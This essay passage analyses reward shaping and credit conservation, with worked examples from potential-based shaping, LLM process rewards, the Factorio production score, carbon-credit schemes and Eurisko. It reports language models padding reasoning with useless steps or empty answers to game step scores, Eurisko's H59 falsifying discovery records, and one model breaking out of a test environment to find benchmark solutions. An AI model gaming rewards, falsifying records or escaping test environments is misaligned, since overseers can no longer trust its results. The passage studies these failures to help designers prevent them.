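Leaving out the discount factor reopens the loophole. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Stepping from the first position to the second earns a bonus of 3. Stepping back brings a penalty of 3, but one step later, so it is discounted to 2.7 and the agent gains 0.3 overall. With the correct formula, the forward step earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and the penalty of 3 for stepping back is again discounted to 2.7, so the agent gains nothing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*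 (2026), in which a language model writes the reward functions, acknowledges that the generated rewards omit this correction and so carry no guarantee. It also warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer runs.

In runs that end, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero. This does no harm in Klassen's example, because every finished run ends at the same goal. But if a run can end in several states, the agent gets a bonus for ending in one with a high potential. To prevent this, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires a potential of zero in every end state.

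### A fully balanced reward has no goal

Physicists call gravity a conservative force because the energy needed to climb a hill depends on where the climb starts and ends, not on the path taken. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) apply this idea to rewards, calling a reward function conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state have the same total discounted reward. They prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the potential-based ones, provided the potential is bounded.

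Telescoping proves one direction, since every endless path from s₀ totals −Φ(s₀). For the other direction, suppose all paths from a state s have the same total, V(s). The agent earns R on the first step and then V(s′), discounted by γ, from the next state s′, so V(s) = R + γV(s′). Setting Φ(s) = −V(s) gives R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the formula in Ng and Harada's paper.

A reward that cancels completely therefore can't define a task. If the bicycle earned only potential-based reward and ran forever, it would receive the same total for riding to the goal, circling or lying on the ground. In Klassen's example, the task is defined entirely by the 100 points for the goal and the 1-point penalty for each move, which don't cancel.

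*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that the balanced part of the reward acts like a change to the learner's initial estimates of future reward. Many learning algorithms store such an estimate for each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based reward with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical updates, and they behave identically under almost all common rules for choosing actions. The potential function is in effect a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

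A good guess should speed up learning, but perhaps only slightly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to how heavily the designers weighted them. The theory suggests this result, because multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten can change which policy is best, while multiplying a potential by ten doesn't.

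A designer can put a goal into a potential function when runs end. If the designer doesn't reset the potential to zero and γ is 1, the total reward is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), the final value minus the initial one. Suppose Φ is the number of kilograms in the correct bins. The sorting robot then earns 1 point for each kilogram it adds and loses 1 for each it takes out, so its total is the net amount sorted. A score for the factory-building game Factorio that subtracts inputs from outputs can also be read as a potential over stocks. The total still doesn't depend on the route, but it is higher for some endings than others, and the designer has to be able to measure the ending correctly.

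### Potentials computed from sensors

A potential function is defined on the true state of the world, but designers usually have only sensor readings. Suppose a cleaning robot's potential Φ is minus the number of dirty patches its camera can see, and γ is again 1. The camera sees four dirty patches at the start, so Φ(s₀) = −4.

Picking up a patch and putting it back earns 1 − 1 = 0, and so does covering a patch with a rug and uncovering it. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner would therefore gain nothing by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. But covering a patch and leaving it covered earns 1 point, the same as delivering it to the bin. If the robot covers all four, it earns 0 − (−4) = 4 points, the full reward for a clean room. Covering is also quicker than delivering, as in Osei's gridworld, so any penalty per action would make covering the better choice.

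Resetting the potential to zero at the end removes the advantage of both hiding dirt and cleaning it up. The robot now earns 4 points whatever it does. If it ignores the dirt, it gets all 4 at the last step, when the potential jumps from −4 to 0. The reason to clean must come from a separate task reward, such as points for the weight of dirt in the bin. If the designers compute that reward from the same camera, hiding dirt may be the best policy, and if it is, the theorem guarantees that shaping won't change that.

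The theorem suggests where to use an unreliable sensor. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to help build the potential. The model can misjudge a scene without changing the best policy, because the guarantee holds for any potential. An agent that fools the model gains some reward early but loses it by the end. Designers could therefore use doubtful measurements in the part of the reward that cancels and keep the ones they trust most for the part that doesn't. But the guarantee applies only to the best policy, so an agent whose training stops early may still pursue the temporary reward.

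Designers may also want to revise a potential during training, as they learn more about which states are promising. The terms still cancel as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the amount added when it entered. If the agent enters a state when the potential is 3, and the designer lowers the potential to 1 and subtracts only 1 when the agent leaves, the agent keeps 2 unearned points. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes an estimate of output length as a potential for language models, warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply when developers update the potential along with the policy.

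Behboudian and colleagues found an error of this sort in a published method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent was training. They proved, and confirmed in experiments, that starting the potential at zero doesn't protect the best policy, although the method's inventors believed it would. Because the learned potential depended on the action as well as the state, the method could lower the value of some actions more than others and so change their order. When the researchers added a correction that restored the guarantee, good advice no longer helped the agent learn faster.

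### Step rewards for language models

Language models have exploited loops in a looser sense. A model solving a math problem writes out reasoning steps, and a reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps helped. Some developers train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step for correctness. If they simply add the scores together, the total is a one-sided counter that rises with each extra step and never falls when a step contributes nothing.

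Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. To train the process reward model, they had another model continue each partial solution eight times and labeled the latest step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. A pointless step can easily pass this test because a capable model can still solve the problem afterwards.

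The small model solved 24.90% of the test problems before training, and 30.58% after training with a reward only for correct answers. When Gao and colleagues added the step scores, its accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training data, and later got worse. The model had learned to write many short steps, such as "Establish formula", and eventually steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. One padded solution earned 146.42 points, when a correct answer was worth 5.

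Delta, one of their two repairs, rewards the differences between neighboring scores. Let r₁, r₂, …, r_K be the scores of the K steps in a solution. The model earns r₁ − r₂ for the first step, r₂ − r₃ for the second, and so on. The next-to-last step earns its own score, and the last earns nothing from the process reward model because the reward for a correct answer covers it. The intermediate scores cancel, so the process rewards for the whole solution add up to r₁.

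In the padded solution, the first five steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. If the solution had ended there, the plain sum of the scores would be 4.78, and the Delta total would be 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.94 + 0 = 0.98. Another hundred steps with a score of 0.9 would add 90 to the plain sum and nothing to the Delta total.

Delta is close to potential-based shaping but lacks its full guarantee. In Ng and Harada's theorem, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, which here would be the question. Delta's total depends on the first step, which the model writes, so the model can still gain up to 1 point with an opening that the process reward model scores highly. This incentive is small compared with the 5 points for a correct answer.

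The other repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so that good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose points. Here is how the small model performed on MATH with each reward:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Correct answers + summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Correct answers + Delta | 30.68 |
| Correct answers + Clip | 30.30 |
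| Correct answers + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Delta prevented the collapse, but it scored 0.1 points higher than rewarding answers alone, which is too small a gain to mean much. Even combining Clip and Delta did not always help. On the larger Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the combination reached 76.00%, against 76.42% for the answer reward alone. Gao and colleagues also tested whether a length penalty would be enough by padding a correct solution with meaningless steps and scoring both versions. The padded version could still score higher.

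*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest score from that point on, and later steps receive no credit. Padding can't raise a minimum, so extra steps no longer increase the reward.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of its step scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average on five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The process reward model scored steps that planned a solution higher than steps that carried it out, so Qwen learned to plan without solving anything. Training on the minimum step score instead stayed stable for over 200 steps and raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone.

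The minimum delayed the gaming but did not end it. At about step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored these openings highly without taking into account that no solution followed. A very short answer also has fewer steps that could score badly, which helps when only the lowest score counts. The same failure appeared in every run that relied on step scores alone.

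Checking some of the final answers helped more. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, and the average rose to 53.3%. But in a run on another model with doubled step rewards, the answer checker marked long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Later work has not made step rewards dependable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which models either padded their solutions or cut them to very few steps, without becoming more accurate. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried step rewards based on a language model's judgments, on rules for checking intermediate values and on the model's uncertainty. None was effective at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on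 LLMs* (2026), another survey, warns that each added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

Some developers leave out the step rewards. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software that surrounds a fixed language model. It proves a version of Ng and Harada's theorem for runs of limited length, with a potential of zero at the end, but in the experiments it sets the potential to zero everywhere and rewards only the quality of the finished work.

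## Scoring output net of input

Designers can score a factory by the value of everything it makes minus the value of everything it uses. As with a potential function, an agent earns nothing for going around a loop and ending with the goods it started with, but it earns more if it ends with more valuable goods. The method can fail if nobody records some losses or if prices don't match what the designers want.

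### The Factorio production score

Factorio is a game in which players mine ore and build machines that turn it into increasingly complex goods, ending with a rocket. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, made it into a test for language models, which play by writing short Python programs. In the open-ended version, the models have to build the largest factory they can. Their production score at time t is

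PS(t) = Σ V(i) (Pᵢ(t) − Cᵢ(t)).

Here Pᵢ(t) is the total amount of item i produced so far, Cᵢ(t) is the total amount consumed, and V(i) is a fixed price. The sum covers every item and fluid in the game.

Suppose ore is worth 3 points, an iron plate 5 and a gear 12. Each gear takes two plates to make, and a recycling machine turns a gear back into two plates. The point values and the recycling machine are invented for this example.

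| Step | Produced | Consumed | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ore | 10 ore | nothing | +30 | 30 |
| Smelt the ore | 10 plates | 10 ore | +20 | 50 |
| Make gears | 5 gears | 10 plates | +10 | 60 |
| Recycle the gears | 10 plates | 5 gears | −10 | 50 |
| Make gears again | 5 gears | 10 plates | +10 | 60 |

Recycling the gears and making them again leaves the score at 60. A score that counted only production would give 250 points for the same five steps, and another 110 for each further round of recycling.

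This matters for the real game's uranium enrichment recipe, which takes in 40 units of uranium-235 and 5 of uranium-238 and returns 41 and 2. The game's statistics record 41 units of uranium-235 as produced and 40 as consumed. A score that counted only production would credit 41 units for a net gain of one, while the production score credits one unit and deducts the three units of uranium-238 that were lost.

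If the records are complete, production minus consumption equals the change in stock. Writing Sᵢ(t) for the amount of item i that exists at time t, the score becomes

PS(t) = Σ V(i) (Sᵢ(t) − Sᵢ(0)),

which is the value of the stock now minus its value at the start. The intermediate stocks telescope away, as in potential-based shaping.

### Losses that nobody records

The game's records aren't complete. According to the Official Factorio Wiki's *Production statistics*, the game counts the items that assemblers, chemical plants and similar machines produce and consume, with separate tabs for buildings and kills. In KiwiHawk's forum thread *Destroyed buildings and bots not included in stats*, another player writes that the statistics leave out the contents of destroyed chests. That is only a player's remark in a thread about kill counts, but it fits what Factorio's developers have written about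 similar cases. In *Lab science flask consumption stats wrong*, a developer explains that the game doesn't record consumption when two partly used science packs merge into one, because the code that moves items has no information about which player to attribute it to. *Spoiled item result doesn't trigger reseach progression*, a thread about a later version of the game than Hopkins and colleagues used, gives a similar reason for leaving spoiled items out of both the production and consumption columns.

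Let Lᵢ(t) be the unrecorded losses of item i. The score is then

PS(t) = Σ V(i) (Sᵢ(t) − Sᵢ(0) + Lᵢ(t)),

so an agent keeps its points for goods that no longer exist. If enemies destroy a chest holding the five gears, the score stays at 60. Abandoned goods also keep their full value, because they remain part of the stock wherever they lie.

This doesn't reward destruction in itself, because an agent that loses five gears needs ten more ore to replace them. But the agent has no reason to look after what it makes. The score also deducts nothing for ore taken from the deposit, and a developer confirms in *Invalid counting of statistics* that mined ore counts as production. At the game's value of 3.1 points per iron ore, an agent that mines 1,000 ore and leaves it in chests earns 3,100 points.

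A missing consumption entry is more dangerous when the agent can reverse the process. In the thread *Production stats seem incorrect*, about an old version of the game, a wiki administrator mentions a bug that left out the materials used in crafting by hand. Suppose this bug applied in the example with gears. The agent would earn 60 points for making five gears by hand, with no deduction for the plates, and lose 10 for recycling them. This one omission would let it gain 50 points per round from the same ten plates, indefinitely. The recycling machine is hypothetical and the developers may have fixed the bug since, so this isn't a known exploit of the environment.

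Counting the stock would expose these errors. The production score uses only flows, without checking them against the factory's actual stock. Subtracting the counted stock from the stock implied by the records gives a residual for each item, which equals Lᵢ if the records contain no other errors. KiwiHawk did this by hand after noticing that some construction drones were missing. Subtracting the drones destroyed from the drones produced gave the number that should have existed. Further tests traced the missing drones to a player-made modification that floods land and destroys whatever is there without adding to the kill count.

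In *Collected asteroid chunks missing from production statistics*, another player, SWeini, reported an error in the opposite direction. SWeini expected production and consumption to balance unless the player threw things into space, but noticed that asteroid chunks had no production entry, which the developers then added.

Designers could go further and score the counted stock directly, so that the agent loses 12 points for each gear destroyed. The data for this is already available, since the environment's later version gives agents a list of every entity in the world and what it contains.

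### Prices that reward useless work

Hopkins and colleagues take their prices from Factorio's own price system. Raw materials have fixed prices: 3.1 for iron ore, 3.6 for copper ore, 3.0 for coal, 2.4 for stone and 8.2 for uranium ore. The price of anything else depends on its cheapest recipe:

V(i) = min over recipes of [βⁿ⁻² × (total price of ingredients) + ln(e + 1) × √C].

Here n is the number of different ingredients, β is about 1.025, e is the energy the recipe requires and C is the base cost of the ingredients. The first term raises an item's value when its recipe has more different ingredients, and the second adds value for the energy required.

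An iron plate takes one iron ore. If smelting it requires an energy of 3, which is again an invented figure, the plate's price is

3.1/1.025 + ln(4) × √3.1 ≈ 3.02 + 2.44 ≈ 5.5.

Smelting one ore therefore raises the score by about 2.4 points.

For a recipe with at least two ingredients, βⁿ⁻² is at least 1, and the energy term is positive. Making an item by its cheapest recipe therefore always raises the score, whether or not the factory needs the item. The price also stays the same no matter how many the agent has already made. Gemini 2, one of the models Hopkins and colleagues tested, made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to short-sighted goals rather than gaming, but the prices gave the model little reason to stop.

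Wrong prices can make a one-way conversion profitable, although they can't do the same for a loop if they stay fixed, because a loop returns the agent to the same stock. Suppose the designers price a gear at 12 points when it is worth 8 to them. The agent earns 2 points for every pair of plates it turns into a gear, and the designers lose 2 points of real value. To maximize its score, the agent would convert all its plates, including those it needs for something better. Counting the stock wouldn't reveal the problem, because the records of where the plates went are accurate.

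The price list can also omit an asset. Players unlock better machines by using up science packs in laboratories. The score deducts the packs as consumption but doesn't assign a value to the technology, so research only lowers the score until the new machines start producing. Of the six models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently invested in research in open-ended play. Around step 3,000 it began to use electric mining drills, and its score grew from about 200,000 to 300,000. An agent that learned mainly from immediate changes in the score would probably avoid the laboratories.

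### Little pressure so far

Hopkins and colleagues ran each of the six models eight times, for up to 5,000 steps per run. They worried about reward hacking through the Python interface or the game engine and saw no direct examples of it, although agents occasionally triggered a reset of the game. They also warn that they applied little optimization pressure. They gave the models instructions but did not train them on the score, so a model could not learn which gaps in the accounts would raise its score most.

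The models were also weak players. Even the best struggled to coordinate more than six machines when making items with over three ingredients. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, October 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with enemies turned off. The run used a different interface and its goal was the rocket, so it didn't test the production score. But GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment to find benchmark solutions. The 2025 models left the score alone, but this is weak evidence that current models would.

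Agents have found a shortcut around the environment's other main measure, throughput. Throughput tasks require a factory to make a set amount of an item in one minute, such as 16 gears. The Factorio Learning Environment's *v0.3.0 SDK Release*, which tested the strongest models of September 2025, reports that many successful agents carried materials by hand and used chests as buffers. The stored items could then satisfy the check for a while without sustained production. To counter this, the evaluators make the agent leave the factory alone for 60 seconds before they test it.

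The waiting period stops deliveries by hand, but a large enough buffer would outlast it. In the release's example of a gear factory, the agent takes 351 iron plates out of a single chest. At two plates per gear, making 16 gears a minute uses 32 plates, so that chest could feed the machine for almost 11 minutes with no new plates. Subtracting the fall in stored plates from the plates used would give the number of plates the factory made. If the machine uses 32 plates and the chest loses 32, the factory has made none. The evaluators instead suggest raising the targets until carrying materials by hand can't keep up.

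Nobody appears to have published a training run on the production score. One reason, according to *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026), is that the full game runs too slowly for reinforcement learning. The paper introduces a simplified simulator and rewards each of 25 achievements only once per run, which is a simpler way than balancing to prevent agents from farming repeated events. Ten agents trained for 10 billion steps each, under far more optimization pressure than the language models faced. They averaged 17.7 achievements, and none built a working factory. They learned to craft machines and place them where an achievement required, but no achievement depended on connecting the machines in a particular way, so agents could still earn one-time rewards for machines that did nothing.

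### Paying factories to destroy their own waste

The carbon market provides better evidence of what determined optimizers do with a badly balanced score. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, industrialized countries could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them toward their own targets. Some of the projects were at factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22, which also produces a waste gas, HFC-23. This gas is so potent that the scheme treated one tonne as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories earned credits by destroying it.

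According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *How the Clean Development Mechanism wastes billions*, Michael Wara and colleagues at Stanford found that most of the scheme's early credits went to HFC-23 projects and were worth an estimated $5 billion by the end of 2012. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* counted only 19 such projects, which accounted for half of all the credits.

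The credits recorded the gas that a factory destroyed but did not subtract the gas that it created. A factory could therefore earn more by creating more waste. The scheme's designers anticipated this and set two limits. They credited at most 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and they capped the amount of HCFC-22 that counted at each plant. If a plant makes y tonnes of HCFC-22, of which at most Y count, and destroys x tonnes of HFC-23, the credited amount is roughly

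min(x, 0.03 × min(y, Y)).

Consider a hypothetical plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, all of it eligible. If it runs its process carefully it creates 150 tonnes of HFC-23, and if it doesn't it can create 300 or 400. It destroys all of it. Here are the tonnes it would receive credit for under different rules:

| Rule | 150 t of waste | 300 t of waste | 400 t of waste |
|---|---|---|---|
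| Credit everything destroyed | 150 | 300 | 400 |
| Credit at most 3 t per 100 t of HCFC-22 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Credit at most 1 t per 100 t of HCFC-22 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Credit waste destroyed minus waste created | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3% ceiling limits the damage by removing the reward for going from 300 tonnes to 400, but it also becomes a target, because the plant can still double its credits by going from 150 to 300. The extra 150 tonnes are worth 1,755,000 credits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide.

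Plants seem to have produced extra HFC-23 to earn credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. EIA (2010), an environmental campaign group, describes two plants that produced waste at a lower rate when they could not earn credits and raised the rate once they could. At several others, HCFC-22 output matched the creditable amount every year, after being lower or more variable before crediting began. EIA has a stake in the matter, but the figures came from the plants' own submissions to the scheme. A change in demand for refrigerant might explain higher output, but demand would be unlikely to match the creditable amount at several plants year after year.

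The plants created the gas, destroyed it and reported both without needing to falsify anything, so a mass balance on HFC-23 would have closed with a residual of zero. This was reward gaming. The accounts were useful only because outsiders could compare one period with another and the amount of waste with the amount of product.

A similar comparison exposed the same behavior in Russia, where plants earned credits under a sister scheme. *Carbon credits scheme linked to increased production of greenhouse gases*, a news report, describes research by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss on two chemical plants there. Waste gas rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, with no corresponding rise in useful product. The waste at one plant, HaloPolymer Perm, included sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆), another greenhouse gas, which the plant also makes for sale. From 2008 to 2010, the plant created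 16.9 tonnes of waste SF₆ for every 100 tonnes of useful SF₆; the report gives 2 tonnes as a comparison. Capping credits at 2 tonnes of waste per 100 tonnes of useful SF₆ would have left about 88% of that waste uncredited.

A ceiling removes the incentive only if it is at or below the lowest rate the plant can achieve. Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, notes that the CDM's original safeguards aimed mainly to set a realistic baseline, an estimate of what a plant would have emitted without the project. But a plant can raise its own baseline by running its process badly. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark instead, and in 2011 the scheme's board lowered the ceiling to 1 tonne per 100 tonnes. In the table, this ceiling makes 150, 300 and 400 tonnes equally profitable before the cost of destroying the waste, so the plant should prefer to create less.

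A low ceiling denies the plant credit for some of the waste it destroys. In the example, it destroys 150 tonnes but receives credit for only 100, and the ceiling alone gives it no reason to destroy the last 50. Munnings, Leard and Bento point out that this kind of undercrediting can offset overcrediting elsewhere, so an incentive to create waste doesn't by itself prove that a project increased total emissions.

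Subtracting the waste created, as in the table's last row, would remove the incentive entirely. In the terms of the Factorio score, HFC-23 would have a negative value. A plant would lose points for creating a tonne and earn them back by destroying it, so releasing it into the air would leave the plant with a loss. But a plant could never earn more than zero this way, and since the CDM was voluntary, no plant would have had a reason to join. The designers of an AI system's reward can impose the penalty, but an agent that loses points for each tonne of waste it creates can gain by hiding some of it from the meter.

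## Conserving credit among the parts of a learning system

The rewards discussed so far go to an agent as a whole. Some learning systems also divide reward among internal parts, such as rules or small programs that take turns acting, and favor the parts that earn the most. A part can then gain an advantage by getting credit for other parts' work or by creating credit from nothing. Several researchers have tried to prevent this by treating credit like money, so that a part can gain only what another part or the outside world pays it. This can stop parts from creating credit, but it doesn't stop the system from tampering with the reward it receives from outside.

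### Eurisko

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for useful ideas in fields ranging from number theory to the design of imaginary battle fleets. Eurisko used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to decide where to look next, and it could write new ones. Each heuristic had a score called Worth. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with higher Worth.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached almost the highest Worth possible, 999. Lenat could not see at first what made it so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was a small case of reward tampering, since H59 falsified the records that determined its score. Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's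 code and so to any safeguard in it. The eventual fix was a small core of code that the heuristics could not modify.

Conserving credit would have solved only part of the problem. Suppose one heuristic discovered a conjecture worth 900 points, and H59 adds its own name as a discoverer. If every listed discoverer gets the full 900, H59's signature creates another 900 points. If the shares must add up to 900, the signature creates no extra points, but H59 can still take 450 from the real discoverer.

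### The bucket brigade

In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end, and the system has to work out which earlier steps made it possible. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, proposed assigning this credit by having rules pay each other. Each rule has a condition, an action and a strength, which serves as its money. Rules post messages, and a rule can act when the current messages satisfy its condition.

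All the rules that could act make bids, and the highest bidders win. A rule of strength s bids

b = c × r × s,

where r is higher for rules with more specific conditions and c is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8. The winner subtracts the bid from its strength and pays it to the rules whose messages satisfied its condition, in equal shares. It then posts its own message, and if that message lets another rule act, it receives a payment in turn. When the outside world pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

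Suppose rule A triggers rule B, B triggers rule C, and C's action earns a reward of 60. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of whatever strength it has. Leaving out what A pays for its own turn, the strengths change as follows:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| After one run | 110 | 100 | 150 | 360 |
| After two runs | 120 | 105 | 195 | 420 |
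| After three runs | 130.5 | 114 | 235.5 | 480 |

In the first run, C pays B 10 and collects 60. In the second, C is stronger and pays B 15, and in the third, B is stronger and pays A 10.5 instead of 10. The reward moves back along the chain by one rule per run. Holland notes that a rule that stays active throughout a long sequence can speed this up, because it is active both when the sequence starts and when the reward arrives.

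The total rises by exactly 60 per run, so the payments balance. They balance because a rule with several suppliers divides its bid among them. If a rule with three suppliers instead paid each one its full bid of 10, it would lose 10 while they gained 30, and the payment would create 20 units of strength. A group of rules that kept triggering one another could then grow stronger without solving a problem. When payments balance, passing them around the group doesn't change its total strength, much as a potential-based reward cancels around a loop.

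Replacing rules can also add strength to the system. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber object in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's scheme has no law of credit conservation, so money can come from nothing and cause inflation. They don't explain exactly how, but in their description of the scheme, new rules with a starting sum replace bankrupt ones. If each new rule starts with 100 and loses all of it in bad bids, ten replacements add 1,000 to the strength of the other rules without any reward from outside. A rule could then sustain itself by setting up situations in which new rules bid too much.

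Holland considered parasitic rules, which would take credit without contributing. Suppose rule C needs both a message and a certain state of the world, and a parasite posts the message without producing the state. The parasite gives up some of its strength to post the message but receives nothing back, because C can't act. After enough losses it is too weak to compete. This protection fails if another rule produces the right state at the same moment, because C then acts and splits the credit it passes back between that rule and the parasite. Holland mentions that the two might become active together but doesn't pursue the case.

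Sharing the outside reward creates the same weakness. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system perform worse. Suppose C would earn 60 alone, but rule D joins in and reduces the reward to 40, which they split equally. D gains 20 minus its bid, C loses 40, and the system loses 20. The accounts still balance, because the rules received exactly the 40 that came in.

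### Conservation without ownership

Two years after Holland's paper, Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed a family of learning systems called PSALMs. According to Kwee and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, these were the first to enforce conservation of total credit:

closing credit = opening credit + external reward − consumption.

The agents in a PSALM bid for the right to act. They can also build and modify other agents and transfer credit, so the system can learn to assign credit as well as solve problems. This gives them much of the freedom that H59 exploited, and Eurisko partly inspired the work. Conservation makes counterfeit credit detectable. If the agents start with 300 units, earn 60 and consume 10, they should have 350. If they have 400, the residual is −50, so an agent has created 50 units.

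If one agent steals 50 units of credit from another, the total stays the same, so checking the total does not reveal the theft. Kwee and colleagues acknowledge that agents in the most developed version, PSALM3, could steal money and use it for a time in ways that did not help the system. It is unclear how much this mattered in practice, because Schmidhuber's thesis reports only a few experiments and describes the computers available as far too weak for self-modification, its main subject.

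*A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) applies the bucket brigade to a neural network, using the strengths of its connections, called weights, as money. When an active unit helps activate another, the connection between them passes a small fraction of its weight back to the connections that activated the first unit. The total weight changes only when reward adds weight or when weight leaks out through the input units.

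Schmidhuber tested the network on a standard small problem, reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Over 20 runs it needed an average of 619 examples to find a solution, but most of the solutions were brittle, and as few as five more training examples could make performance worse. Reaching a stable solution took an average of about 674 presentations of each of the four possible inputs. Keeping the total weight constant evidently doesn't ensure that it ends up on the right connections.

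### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine adds property rights to conservation. It consists of many small programs, or agents, each with its own wealth. At any moment one agent owns the whole world, so only that agent may act on it, collect reward from it or sell it.

The agents trade ownership of the world in a series of auctions. Each agent simulates its action, estimates the value of the resulting state, and bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, collects any reward, and receives the winning bid in the next auction. As in double-entry bookkeeping, each payment between agents subtracts from one the same amount it adds to the other.

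Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of colored blocks. The machine has to copy the color order of the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time among the last three stacks, and then declare that it is done. A correct copy earns a reward equal to the number of blocks in the first stack, and anything else earns nothing. The agents evolved into three types. Cleaners removed wrong blocks from the second stack, stackers added correct ones, and closers declared the puzzle finished.

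Here is a simplified round with a reward of 10 and invented bids:

| Owner | Pays for the world | Sells it for | Reward | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Stacker | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Closer | 9 | not sold | 10 | 1 |

The cleaner's payment of 4 goes to whichever agent owned the world before. Together the agents gain 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, which equals the reward.

An idle agent can no longer get a share just by being present. To own the world after the stacker's turn, it has to outbid the closer's 9, for example by bidding 9.5. If it does nothing and then sells to the closer for 9, it loses 0.5. If it removes correct blocks, the next bid will probably be lower and it will lose more.

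Baum and Durdanovic give a general argument for this design. Suppose a new agent joins and gains g, while all the other agents together gain h compared with before. If money is conserved, and ignoring taxes,

g + h = increase in outside reward.

If trades are voluntary and the other agents accept only profitable ones, h can't be negative, so g can't be larger than the increase in reward. The newcomer can therefore get rich only by helping the system earn more. An owner that doesn't like the price can refuse to sell by making the highest bid itself, which costs nothing because it pays itself. The argument assumes that agents trade sensibly. Agents that bid too much lose money to others until the system removes them.

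The machine also stops new rules from adding money to the system. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum can create a mutated copy of itself, but it has to pay the copy's starting sum from its own wealth. In return it receives a share of the copy's profits, usually about a tenth. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting sum, the system removes it and returns its remaining money to its creator. The first agents start with nothing, so no money exists until one of them earns a reward. The only other flow of money is a small tax on computing time.

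In its best run, the machine solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks in the first stack, using hundreds of agents in sequence, although the reward came only at the end. Baum and Durdanovic had given it a function for this run that counts correctly placed blocks. Without that function, the machine solved puzzles with about 50 blocks. The other learning methods they tried, including neural networks and genetic programming, solved puzzles with at most eight blocks. The machine also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

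### Breaking the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the machine with each rule relaxed. When they broke the conservation of money in various ways, the system learned to exploit any way of creating money and did not solve the hard problems. This is the most direct evidence that conservation matters, but they report it only briefly, without saying which loopholes they opened or how far performance fell. Losing money was also harmful, since the economy collapsed into essentially random agents if the tax drained money too quickly.

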